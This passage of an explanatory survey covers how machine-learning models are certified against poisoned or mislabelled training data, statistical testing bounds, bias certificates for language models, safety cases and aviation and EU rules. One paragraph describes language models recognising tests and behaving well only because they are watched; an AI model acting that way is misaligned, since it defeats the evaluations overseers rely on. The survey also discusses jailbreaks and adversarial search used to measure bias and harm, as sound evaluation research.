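A neural network has no such formula for its predictions. Training changes its weights in many small steps, and a wrong label affects both the step that uses it and every later one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower and an upper bound for each weight and updates the bounds at every step. The final bounds form a box that contains every network the alternative training sets could produce. If all the networks in the box give the same answer for a case, the prediction is certified.

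For example, a model with a single weight, *w*, might predict *w* for everyone and be trained on the four labels 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each training step moves *w* halfway towards the average label. That average is 0.75, but if one label may be wrong, the correct average could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 1. If *w* starts at 0, the first step moves it to somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5.

After the second step, the true range is 0.375 to 0.75, but the simplest interval calculation gives 0.25 to 0.875 because it treats *w* and the size of the next change as unrelated. It therefore combines the highest *w* with the largest upward move, which is possible only from the lowest *w*. After a third step, the true range is 0.44 to 0.88, but the calculated range is 0.06 to 1.25.

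The researchers measured this looseness on 128 artificial data points with a model of ten weights. They allowed only one wrong label, so they could also retrain the model on every possible alternative. The interval method took about two seconds, and the widths of its bounds added up to 340. Encoding all of training as one optimisation problem reduced the total to 15 but took 54 minutes. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) also uses optimisation to get tighter bounds than intervals do.

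The interval method usually less than doubles training time, so Sosnin and colleagues could try it on more realistic tasks. In one, they trained a network to tell normal from abnormal scans of the retina, leaving out a rare condition called drusen. They then trained only its last layer on batches of 3,000 scans with drusen and 3,000 without. About 600 of the drusen scans in each batch could have been mislabeled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network. In another test, they retrained the later layers of a steering network on a video with difficult lighting. The guaranteed limit on its error grew as they allowed more of the recorded steering angles to be slightly wrong.

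These results depend on favourable conditions. The bounds are tighter when training uses large batches, in which a few wrong records have less influence, and makes few passes through the data. They are looser for larger networks and for tasks with more than two classes.

Another approach changes the model so that the proof becomes easy. Deep partition aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. A wrong label can affect only one vote. If 3,000 models split 1,700 to 1,300 between two answers, no set of 199 wrong labels can reverse the result. On handwritten digits, this method gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every comparison, but training its 3,000 models took about 20 hours, while the interval bounds took seconds. Its guarantee applies only to the voting system, so a bank that already uses a single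 network would have to replace that network.

### Exact certification of training

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes the first method for ordinary step-by-step training that is both sound and complete. The method uses a single optimisation problem that covers the possible changes to the data, every training step and the model's answers on test cases. Each record has a variable, set to 0 or 1, that determines whether that record changes. A solver then looks for the changes that do the most harm.

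Each solution the solver finds is an altered training set, so anyone can confirm the damage by retraining on it. The solver also calculates an upper limit on the damage any permitted change could do. If the greatest damage found equals that limit, the solver has proved the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the limit still guarantees that no permitted change can do more damage.

This is still far from practical use. The models in the experiments have a single linear layer, and the training sets contain 80, 100 and 320 records. On the set of 100 artificial points, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels could be wrong. Changing up to five labels allows about 79 million alternative training sets, and allowing a sixth change raises the number to about 1.3 billion. Earlier methods that only compute bounds on the weights could not guarantee an accuracy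 above 0% in any of these experiments, partly because each wrong record matters more in such small datasets.

The results can still show how bad data harm a model. On 320 records of diabetes patients, for example, the solver found a way to alter 50 labels that made the training error rise and fall repeatedly instead of settling.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn, which avoids following each training step. That description is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Sosnin and colleagues note that the paper's guarantees may therefore be incomplete for real ones.

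Both Abstract Gradient Training and the exact method assume that the starting weights, the order of the records and the training settings stay fixed, so their certificates do not cover a network trained from another random seed. Developers often choose settings such as the number of training steps by seeing what works on their data. If the data had been different, they might have chosen other settings, and the certificates do not account for that.

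### When the bias model is wrong

All these proofs depend on the assumed number and kind of errors. The bank could estimate the number by checking a sample of its records against the original payment histories. If it checked 200 and found two wrong labels, it might allow for 1%. But if the true rate were 3%, a sample of 200 would still contain two errors or fewer about 6% of the time. In the mortgage data, allowing for 3% instead of 1% reduces the share of predictions that are certain from 61.3% to 16.2%. The check would also miss the main problem if the people doing it counted late payments as defaults, as the clerks did.

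A bias model that allows any label to be wrong covers errors whose cause nobody has identified. If clerks treated seasonal workers unfairly, for example, the proof holds even if the bank never considered seasonal work, provided the total number of wrong labels stays within the limit. However, a systematic bias can easily make more labels wrong than a proof can allow for. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) allowed systematic errors in up to 10% of labels, which substantially reduced accuracy and fairness in every model tested. Methods designed to correct biased data often failed too.

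The problem is worse when the labels measure the wrong thing, as in the American health program that used the cost of care to estimate need. In that program, the label could be too low for every patient with poor access to care. If the data identify those patients, a bias model can allow for errors in all of their labels and no others; otherwise it has to allow for errors in anyone's label. Meyer and colleagues tested a regression model that predicts people's exact incomes, and required each prediction to stay within $2,000. When up to 7% of the recorded incomes could be off by as much as $4,000, they could not certify any of the predictions.

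A prediction can be proved stable and still be wrong. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if no permitted change to the data alters it, and "certified correct" if it also matches the true answer. Checking correctness requires the true answer, which the bank does not have for a new applicant.

Shortcuts can make wrong predictions easier to certify because they separate the training labels cleanly. Suppose 950 of 1,000 chest scans with a metal token show pneumonia, and 50 of 1,000 scans without it do. If no other attribute separates the scans nearly as well, a decision tree will split on the token. Even if up to 100 labels are wrong, at least 85% of the scans with the token show pneumonia, so every prediction is certified, including a prediction of pneumonia for a healthy patient whose scan shows the token. To overturn that prediction, a bias model would have to allow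 for more than 900 missing scans of healthy patients with the token. A developer who had not noticed the token would have little reason to allow for them.

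## Testing what cannot be proved

A radiologist could expose the model's error on that healthy patient by reading the scan and comparing the two diagnoses. This would work without a formula for pneumonia, even if the radiologist had not noticed the token.

Testing requires only some inputs and a way to judge the outputs, so developers use it when they cannot state the property they want to prove or cannot finish the proof. Each test is one ordinary run of the model, whatever its size, while exact verifiers still struggle with transformers of two or three layers. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lumos* that commercial language models are also hard to verify because their developers keep the weights private and a verifier's bounds become very loose on models of this kind. They consider the statistical guarantee from testing the strongest one available for such systems.

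A test can also reveal a failure that nobody had thought to forbid. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) judge that failures in machine learning models are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect model. Testers therefore try to establish how often a model fails.

### What a clean result supports

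If a model fails on a share *p* of cases, it passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on a model's failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time.

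Small samples support much weaker claims. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which concerns when a language model should decline to answer, reports one result with no failures in 41 cases and another with none in 22. The upper bounds on the failure rates are 7% and 13%. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a slightly stricter formula, 1 − (*α*/2)^(1/*n*). They also want a lower bound, so they split the permitted error *α* between the two. At 95% confidence, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.12% for 3,000 tests without a failure.

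Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. A chatbot that fails once in ten million answers will fail about 100 times in a billion, and it would take 30 million tests without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to one in ten million.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 3,000 video frames come from 30 car journeys, and the model either handles a whole journey correctly or fails throughout it. The tester then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%. Independence also fails if developers repair the model until it passes a set of cases and then count those cases as evidence, so they need to test the repaired model on new cases.

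The bound also depends on how many failures the judge catches. If a judge misses half of a model's failures, 3,000 tests with no reported failure support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for a treatment's side effects when they report none.

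### When a hidden group becomes more common

Bensalem and colleagues define the failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs:

failure rate = Σ *O*(*x*) × *e*(*x*).

Here *O*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* comes up in use, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the model is wrong about *x* and 0 if it is right. Engineers call *O* the operational profile. If the profile changes, the failure rate can change even though the model stays the same.

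Suppose the bank tests its model on 10,000 applicants, of whom 50 (0.5%) are seasonal workers. The model misjudges 40% of the seasonal workers and 3% of everyone else. The 20 failures among seasonal workers add 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. The bank counts about 319 failures in total and calculates an upper bound of 3.5% on the error rate. Chance alone typically moves such a total by about 18 from one sample to the next, so the bank would not notice the extra 20. If the files had a column for seasonal earnings, the bank would easily notice 20 errors among 50 people.

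The bank then opens branches in seaside towns, and seasonal workers become 20% of its applicants.

| | Seasonal workers' share | Error from seasonal workers | Error from everyone else | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the tests | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 3.0 points | 3.2% |
| In use | 20% | 8.0 points | 2.4 points | 10.4% |

The bank did not miscalculate its bound of 3.5%, but the bound was valid only for the tested mix.

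A perfect test record has the same limitation. After 3,000 clean tests, a model could still fail on every member of a group that makes up 0.1% of cases. If no kind of case becomes more than *K* times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of *K*. Seasonal workers became 40 times as common, so a bound of 0.1% would have become 4%. But to use this rule, the bank would need a value of *K* that holds for groups it has never identified, and no such value exists for cases that were absent from the tests.

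The alternative is to test the group itself. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the 3/*n* rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If the model had been right about all 50 seasonal workers, the bound for them would still have been about 6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 seasonal workers, with no errors among them. A random sample would need about 600,000 applicants to include that many, so the bank would have to seek out seasonal workers. It can do that only if it knows that seasonal work matters.

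### Choosing the tests

Testers can learn more from the same number of tests by choosing them well, but several test designs work only if someone has named the attribute to test.

| Design | What it can reveal | What someone must name |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Errors on the same mix as the training data | Nothing |
| Data from another site | Reliance on anything that differs between the sites | The site |
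| Paired inputs | The effect of one attribute | The attribute |
| Stress tests | The effect of a difficult condition | The condition |
| Adversarial search | Failures that random tests would rarely hit | What counts as a failure |
| Monitoring in use | Failures on the actual mix of cases | Nothing |

Held-out data share the habits of the training data, so they did not expose the gallbladder networks' reliance on the surgeons' instruments.

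Data from another hospital can break such a link even if nobody has identified it, as happened with the pneumonia network. But a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because the new hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose.

Kheiri and colleagues try to separate these explanations by turning their experiment on lung-cancer slides into a score. The score is the change in error rate on the cancer type still missing from a centre's training slides, minus the change on the type they put back. In the run described earlier, errors rose on adenocarcinoma and fell on squamous samples, giving a score of 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. A score near 0 would indicate that the model relies little on the centre's traces. The score may overstate this reliance, because some of the fall in squamous errors could come from the model learning what squamous cancer looks like on that centre's slides.

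A tester can measure the effect of one attribute directly by using paired inputs, changing a patient's race or an applicant's name, leaving everything else alone, and comparing the answers. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) applied this method to questions about the care of seriously ill patients and found a bias rate of 26% (95% confidence interval 20% to 31%). Human graders judged that the answers should not differ for 91% of the pairs. For the rest, a difference could be medically appropriate, so people still had to decide what counted as bias.

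A paired test can miss a bias if the tester did not think to vary the feature that triggers it. Basu and Chakraborty, in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 language models 3,000 short cases from ten fields where decisions have serious consequences. Besides names, they varied people's credentials and whether the wording was positive or negative. Credentials produced an average bias of 5.8% and wording 5.0%, and an auditor who changed only the names would have found neither.

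Stress tests apply a difficult condition, such as blur, poor light or a pasted hospital token, to many inputs. A tester can also stress the mix of cases by checking the error rate in each recorded group and asking what would happen if that group grew. Like a fairness audit, this check can expose a weakness on seasonal workers only if recorded attributes such as age and housing happen to identify them.

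### Searching for failures

Adversarial search uses the results of earlier tests to choose harder ones. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) starts from a chosen attribute, such as gender, and generates pairs of realistic questions that differ only in that attribute. It repeatedly rewrites the questions to draw more biased answers from the model being tested. Another language model gives an answer a high score only if it shows bias that the user did not ask for and that is irrelevant to the question. Older tests often did not make this distinction and could count a model's warning about bias as bias.

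This kind of search finds failures that a random sample would probably miss, but it does not measure how often users will encounter them. If the search finds no failures, the 3/*n* rule does not apply, because the tester did not draw the inputs at random.

Nazeri and colleagues use a search to find a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the exact probability of the whole answer. The researchers steer the model towards harmful answers, then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the harmful ones they find. If a search found two such answers with probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00001, the model's chance of a harmful answer to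 that prompt would be at least 0.00003.

This lower bound needs no confidence level, provided the judge is right that the answers are harmful. Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero until it finds a harmful answer, and in one of the researchers' examples it found none. The method can prove that a model is too dangerous for some purpose, but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers.

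### Monitoring the model in use

Since developers cannot foresee every environment, Bensalem and colleagues also recommend estimating reliability from records of the system in operation. The bank's first 1,000 decisions after the seaside branches opened would include about 104 errors instead of the expected 32, which would be a clear warning even if nobody had thought of seasonal work.

But the bank would have to know which decisions were wrong. Borrowers may take months to default, and if the model's mistake is to reject reliable seasonal workers, the repayment records will never show it. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects, though this would cost money.

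In medicine or driving, a model's failure in use may injure someone, so monitoring cannot replace testing beforehand. Monitoring is best at detecting that the mix of cases has changed since the tests.

### Counting active neurons

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests run, for example the share of its lines. Neuron coverage adapts this idea to neural networks. In its simplest form, it is the share of neurons that at least one test activates.

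Bensalem and colleagues doubt the analogy between testing programs and testing neural networks. A neuron has no clear meaning of the kind programmers give each variable, so coverage may be unrelated to the property the tester cares about.

The toy pneumonia model from earlier, whose single hidden neuron computes *a* + 2*m*, illustrates the problem. The neuron is on for an ill patient at the first hospital and off for a healthy patient at the second, and the model classifies both correctly. These two tests cover both states of the neuron but do not reveal that the hospital marker decides every answer.

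Coverage may help a tester decide what to try next. If no test has switched a neuron on, the tests have not exercised whatever depends on it, and the tester could look for inputs that switch it on. Neuron activity can also carry information about the task, as it did in the patterns that Geng and colleagues extracted for digits. Finer measures count combinations of neurons or ranges of their values, which are harder to cover with a handful of tests. But high coverage is not evidence of a low failure rate, because it doesn't measure whether the answers were right or how common the inputs are.

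### Guarantees for nearly all inputs

Some methods fall between testing and proof. They draw random inputs and derive a guarantee about nearly all the others. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues contrast these methods with exact verification in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025). An exact tool calculates a set that contains the network's output for every input in a region, while a probabilistic tool's set contains the output with high probability for an input drawn from the region according to a stated distribution.

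The verification toolbox NNV3, which Tumlin and colleagues describe, has such a mode. According to NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup*, the program samples inputs, trains a simpler model to imitate the network on them, and calculates the simpler model's possible outputs. Because the imitation is imperfect, the program also runs both models on a fresh sample, called the calibration set, and enlarges the set of possible outputs by nearly the largest difference between them. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, the property holds with the stated probability.

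Two figures describe the guarantee. Coverage is the share of inputs, under the sampling distribution, whose outputs fall inside the set. Confidence is the probability that the calibration sample was good enough to achieve that coverage. Tumlin and colleagues require at least 0.999 for both and report that this takes 9,230 calibration samples per property.

The number follows from a short calculation. The examples in NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* enlarge the set by the second-largest difference in the sample. Let *t* be the value that 99.9% of all differences stay below. The set is too small only if the second-largest difference in the sample is below *t*, which means that at most one of the *m* samples exceeds *t*. The probability of this is

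0.999^*m* + *m* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*m*−1).

The first term is the chance that no sample exceeds *t*, and the second is the chance that exactly one does. With 9,230 samples, about nine should exceed *t*, and the chance of seeing none or one is just under 0.001, compared with just over 0.001 for 9,229 samples. Using the largest difference instead would remove the second term and reduce the requirement to 6,905 samples. The condition would then match the one for a run of clean tests with a permitted failure rate of 0.1% and a confidence of 99.9%.

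Tumlin and colleagues tried this on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They picked three of the 72 properties in a set of competition problems, each allowing pixel values to change by up to 1/255. The tool verified all three in about two minutes each. They present this as showing that the method is feasible, not as a study of how far it scales.

The method also works on networks that label every pixel of a street scene or a lung X-ray. For each sample, NNV records only the largest rescaled difference across all the outputs, so that one guarantee covers every pixel. Separate guarantees for each pixel would not work because the permitted failure rates add up. With 0.1% allowed for each of 1,000 pixels, the simple bound on the chance of at least one error reaches 100%.

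The weak point is the sampling distribution. Suppose a network fails only when 20 particular pixels all change in particular directions, and the sampler moves each pixel up or down at random. That combination occurs in about one in a million samples, so 9,230 samples would miss it more than 99% of the time. The guarantee would still be correct, since far more than 99.9% of random changes are harmless. But an attacker could search for the harmful combination, and an exact verifier would have to account for it.

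Randomised smoothing also uses sampling, and its guarantee does cover the worst input in a region. However, the guarantee applies to a version of the model that adds random noise to its inputs, not to the original model.

These guarantees, like ordinary local robustness, cover small changes to a given image, so the program has to draw a new calibration set for every image.

### Certificates of bias in language models

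The same statistics can certify a language model without access to its weights. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race. They put the same randomly chosen text before each prompt, collect the answers, and use a program to detect bias. After 50 draws of the random text, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability that the model responds without bias.

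Some of the added text is random tokens, and some is jailbreaks (instructions written to get past a model's safety training) that the researchers mix together and alter at random. The table gives average results for 250 sets of prompts about people's occupations. The prompts in each set differ only in the person's gender.

| Model | Unbiased, nothing added | Certified range, random text | Certified range, mixed jailbreaks |
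|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

A model that gives no biased answers in 50 draws still gets a lower limit of only 93%, so the best results depend on the sample size as much as on the model. GPT-4 was unbiased 99.9% of the time when the researchers used their main jailbreak unaltered, so testing only that version would have missed the weakness that the random variations exposed.

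These models are now old, but the method's assumptions also apply to new ones. The tester must draw prompts independently from the distribution they wrote, and real users may not write such prompts. The tester must also name the attribute being tested. The certificate covers bias as the detection program defines it, and the program matched people's judgement in 76% of cases on these prompts.

Later work uses richer distributions. Chaudhary and colleagues describe them in a programming language called *Lumos*, which can combine concepts at random into conversations, medical questions or driving scenes. They found with high confidence that a version of the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in scenes of right turns in the rain. They still rely on outside programs to judge the answers, and consider designing a flawless judge an open problem.

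*BEAVER* (2025) combines proof with sampling. It calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability of a risky output for each prompt, so only the choice of prompts introduces statistical uncertainty. Using 300 independently drawn prompts for each task, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a test for leaks of private information were risky for each of five models. A similar method could in principle test for bias if someone could define a biased answer precisely.

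Language models that judge other models can be biased too. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adds random noise to a judge's scores to limit the influence of irrelevant changes in what the judge reads. The resulting guarantee applies only to one fixed batch of judgements and one way of generating the changes. Unusually for such a guarantee, it also covers unknown sources of bias if their effect is no larger than that of the tested changes, but nobody can check the size of an effect whose source they have not identified.

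All these certificates also assume that a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Current language models sometimes recognise tests, and a prompt that opens with a well-known jailbreak is easy to recognise. If a model recognised 2,700 of 3,000 tests and behaved well because of it, only the other 300 would be evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. A developer cannot reliably count the recognised tests, because a model may recognise one without any mention of it in its output.

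## Judging a safety case that combines proofs and tests

Whoever decides whether to use a model will usually have several kinds of evidence. The bank, for example, might have two proofs, an error count from 10,000 test applicants and a hand check of 200 old records. An assurance case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the concern is injury. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

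A safety case breaks its main claim into claims small enough for evidence to support directly. An assessor then checks whether the evidence supports each small claim, and whether the small claims together establish the main one.

### A case for the bank's model

Suppose the bank's main claim is that its model is acceptable for deciding on loans of up to $10,000 at all its branches.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Basis |
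|---|---|---|
| Changing only the recorded gender never changes the decision | A verifier's result for all permitted inputs | Proof |
| Raising only the income never turns an approval into a rejection | A verifier's result for all permitted inputs | Proof |
| The model misjudges at most 3.5% of applicants like those tested | Results for 10,000 applicants | Test |
| At most 1% of the repayment labels are wrong | A hand check of 200 records | Test, plus judgement about what counts as a default |
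| Future applicants will resemble the tested ones | A comparison of ages, incomes and regions | Judgement about the data |

The last claim in this safety case fails if seasonal workers become more common, as in the earlier example of the seaside branches. The error rate can then triple even though both proofs and the test result are still correct. Comparing ages, incomes and regions might not reveal the change, because none of those columns records seasonal work.

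Stronger proofs would hardly improve the safety case. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure of each of the two proved claims, allowing for bugs in the verifier, 95% sure of each of the two tested claims, and 80% sure that future applicants will resemble the tested ones. If the main claim needs all five, the assessor can be at most 80% sure that they all hold. The doubts add up to 30.2%, so the lower limit is 69.8%. Removing all doubt about the proofs would raise that limit only to 70%.

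In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why an argument might fail, and engineers try to list and answer the defeaters of each claim. If nobody has thought of "seasonal work", the bank can't list it, but it can still list "an attribute we have not identified becomes more common". It can answer that defeater by limiting the claim to existing branches, testing separately before opening new ones, and lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants.

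Writing out the safety case also shows when a proof doesn't support any of its main claims. Khlaaf and Ryan find it unclear which claim a proof of local robustness could support, since nobody can predict all the future inputs around which the model's answer should stay constant. If the bank proved local robustness for its 10,000 test applicants, none of the five claims would become more certain. The proof would support a narrower claim, such as that rounding errors in those applicants' account balances do not change the model's decisions about them.

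A learned component is often one part of a larger system. Bensalem and colleagues propose analysing the whole system first, then the component, and then working out how statistical guarantees about the component carry over to the system. An unlisted attribute can make that last step unsound. Suppose a car's camera network misses a pedestrian in 10% of video frames, and the car brakes if the network detects the pedestrian in any of ten frames. If the misses are independent, the network misses all ten frames once in ten billion encounters. But suppose the network never detects people in a certain kind of reflective coat, which one pedestrian in 10,000 wears. The car then fails to brake at least once in 10,000 encounters, a million times as often. In tests of single frames, the coat would raise the miss rate by only about 0.01 percentage points.

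### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out the evidence it expects for machine learning in the second issue of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA offers it as guidance to companies seeking approval but does not present it as definitive.

The paper accepts tests for most purposes. Companies should test the trained model against its requirements and confirm that the test cases cover every requirement. They should also test it in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and on inputs from outside its intended range. EASA considers formal methods promising for showing robustness but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, finds that formal methods can help meet several of the paper's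 objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, though it recommends no particular tool.

EASA does expect formal or similar methods at one step. After training, engineers convert a model so that it runs on the aircraft's computer, and they must verify that the conversion has not damaged its properties. This is an easier property to write than "recognises a runway", because it only compares two models:

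for every input *x* in the stated range, |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *δ*.

Here *f* is the trained model, *g* is the converted one and *δ* is the permitted difference. The proof doesn't require a definition of a runway. But it would also succeed if *f* relied on a shortcut, and *g* would then rely on it too.

The paper asks companies to look for errors and bias in their data, including faults introduced by sensors, annotators, reliance on a single source and data cleaning. To check completeness, they can divide the operating conditions into boxes and count the examples in each. Four conditions, such as altitude, distance, time of day and visibility, with ten intervals each, give 10,000 boxes. An empty box reveals a gap in the data, but the count cannot reveal gaps in a condition that nobody has listed. EASA acknowledges that no one can codify every background that can appear in an image, and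 that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

It also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model may do in use than in training. One classical formula limits this gap, with probability 1 − *δ*, to

√((*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*).

*N* is the number of training examples, *δ* is now the permitted chance that the limit fails, and *d* measures how many labellings the chosen type of model can fit. If *d* is a million, ten million examples give a limit of about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing the limit to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA concludes that such limits are often too loose for large models and suggests using a large separate test set instead. Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the examples.

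Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025 and published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The 2025 proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and is meant to extend to other parts of aviation later. The third issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with no person present. EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second regulatory proposal in 2026. In September, the aviation journalist Ryan described the agency as moving towards separate requirements for each domain (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

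### International standards and the AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on the robustness of neural networks. The first part (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second (ISO, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. It covers four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance (which inputs matter to an answer) and reachability (which states a system can get into). According to a summary of the standard, a method may return a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. ISO still lists a third part, on statistical methods, as a draft on which voting has closed. Following these documents is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A company that follows the second part learns how to produce a proof but still has to decide which properties its product needs.

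The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including models that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against those they find. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

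Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and providers must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article requires a formal proof. A separate article on risk management requires providers to test the system against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance.

| Document | Formal proof | Tests | Examination of data for bias |
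|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Formal or similar methods expected for converted models | Accepted for most objectives | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Explains how to prove robustness | Complementary | Outside its subject |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Not required | Sets standards for test data | Required |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not required | Accepted as evidence of accuracy | Only for systems that keep learning in use |

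The bank could comply with Article 10 and still miss seasonal work. EU law does not generally forbid lenders to treat seasonal workers differently, so an examiner might look for seasonal work only if it were a proxy for a protected attribute, such as ethnic origin. Detailed standards may make the examination more thorough. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, expects providers to rely mainly on two European standards, EN 18284 on dataset quality and EN 18283 on managing bias.

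The timetable has also been in dispute. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to changes in the rules. The European Commission had proposed postponing the duties for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed letting more providers process sensitive personal data to detect bias, which could help auditors whose records lack race or ethnicity.

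### Limiting what the system can do

An engineer who cannot prove enough about a model can sometimes prove a property of the system around it. For example, a learned driving program might control a car's speed while a short conventional program monitors the radar and brakes whenever the distance to the car ahead falls below a safe limit. Engineers can verify the short program, and their proof holds whatever the learned program does, even if an unlisted attribute influences it. The proof still assumes that the radar is accurate and that the road has enough grip.

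EASA's paper allows a similar arrangement, in which a monitor checks the model's output and a traditional backup takes over if necessary. This can compensate for gaps in the evidence about how the model learned or how well people can explain the model, but the company must still do the safety assessment.

The method works only if there is an action that is safe whenever the checker intervenes. The bank's checker could cap total lending at $5 million, which would limit the loss from bad approvals. But it could not help a reliable seasonal worker whom the model rejects, because neither approval nor rejection is always safe.

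*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves a system property for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. The network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

The researchers model the body as a single well-mixed volume *V*. At time *t* after a dose *D*, the dose contributes a concentration of

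*D* *k*ₐ / (*V*(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ)) × (e^(−*k*ₑ*t*) − e^(−*k*ₐ*t*)),

where *k*ₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and *k*ₑ the rate at which it removes it. This rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so it equals *kD* for some number *k* that depends on the patient. If *f*(*c*) is the dose that the network chooses at concentration *c*, and *C* is the safe limit, the network has to satisfy

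for every *c* from 0 to *C*: *c* + *k* *f*(*c*) ≤ *C*.

For example, if the limit is 40 milligrams per litre, the current level is 28, and each 100 milligrams adds at most 2, the network may give up to 600 milligrams.

Marabou, a neural-network verifier, can check this condition because it involves only one decision and is linear in the dose. The researchers then used Rocq, a program that checks proofs written by people, to show that the condition is enough for any number of doses. Each new dose comes after the previous one has peaked, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. The new dose adds no more than the remaining room below the limit, so the total stays below the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies. Verifiers that simulate a system step by step usually cannot give a guarantee over unlimited time, because their approximation errors accumulate.

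The Rocq proof relies only on the network meeting the condition, not on any other detail of the network. It would therefore also apply to an unverified network followed by one line of code that reduces any dose above (*C* − *c*)/*k* to that amount. The hospital would then not need to verify the network, however large it was.

### What the drug-dosing proof assumes

The theorem is about equations that model the body, and a patient's body may not follow them. Suppose the volume of the patient in the example is 20% smaller than stated. The same 600 milligrams then adds 15 to the level instead of 12, and the level reaches 43. The simulation that produced the training data adjusted the volume for age and weight, but the verified condition uses one fixed value because an adjusted value would have made it non-linear. The researchers chose the one-volume model because it is easy to analyse, and they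 acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin exist. They also assume that patients swallow the drug, but doctors treating severe infections of the blood or organs normally give it into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it.

The formal statement also has a gap, because the paper's definition of total concentration includes only the doses that the controller gives and leaves out any drug already in the patient. Suppose a patient starts with a level of 30, and by the second dose 20 of that remains, plus 6 from the first dose. The theorem includes only the 6 and permits a further 34, which would take the real level to 60. A controller that used the measured level of 26 would avoid this, and the same reasoning could apply to it. A proof checker cannot detect this gap, because the theorem as written is true.

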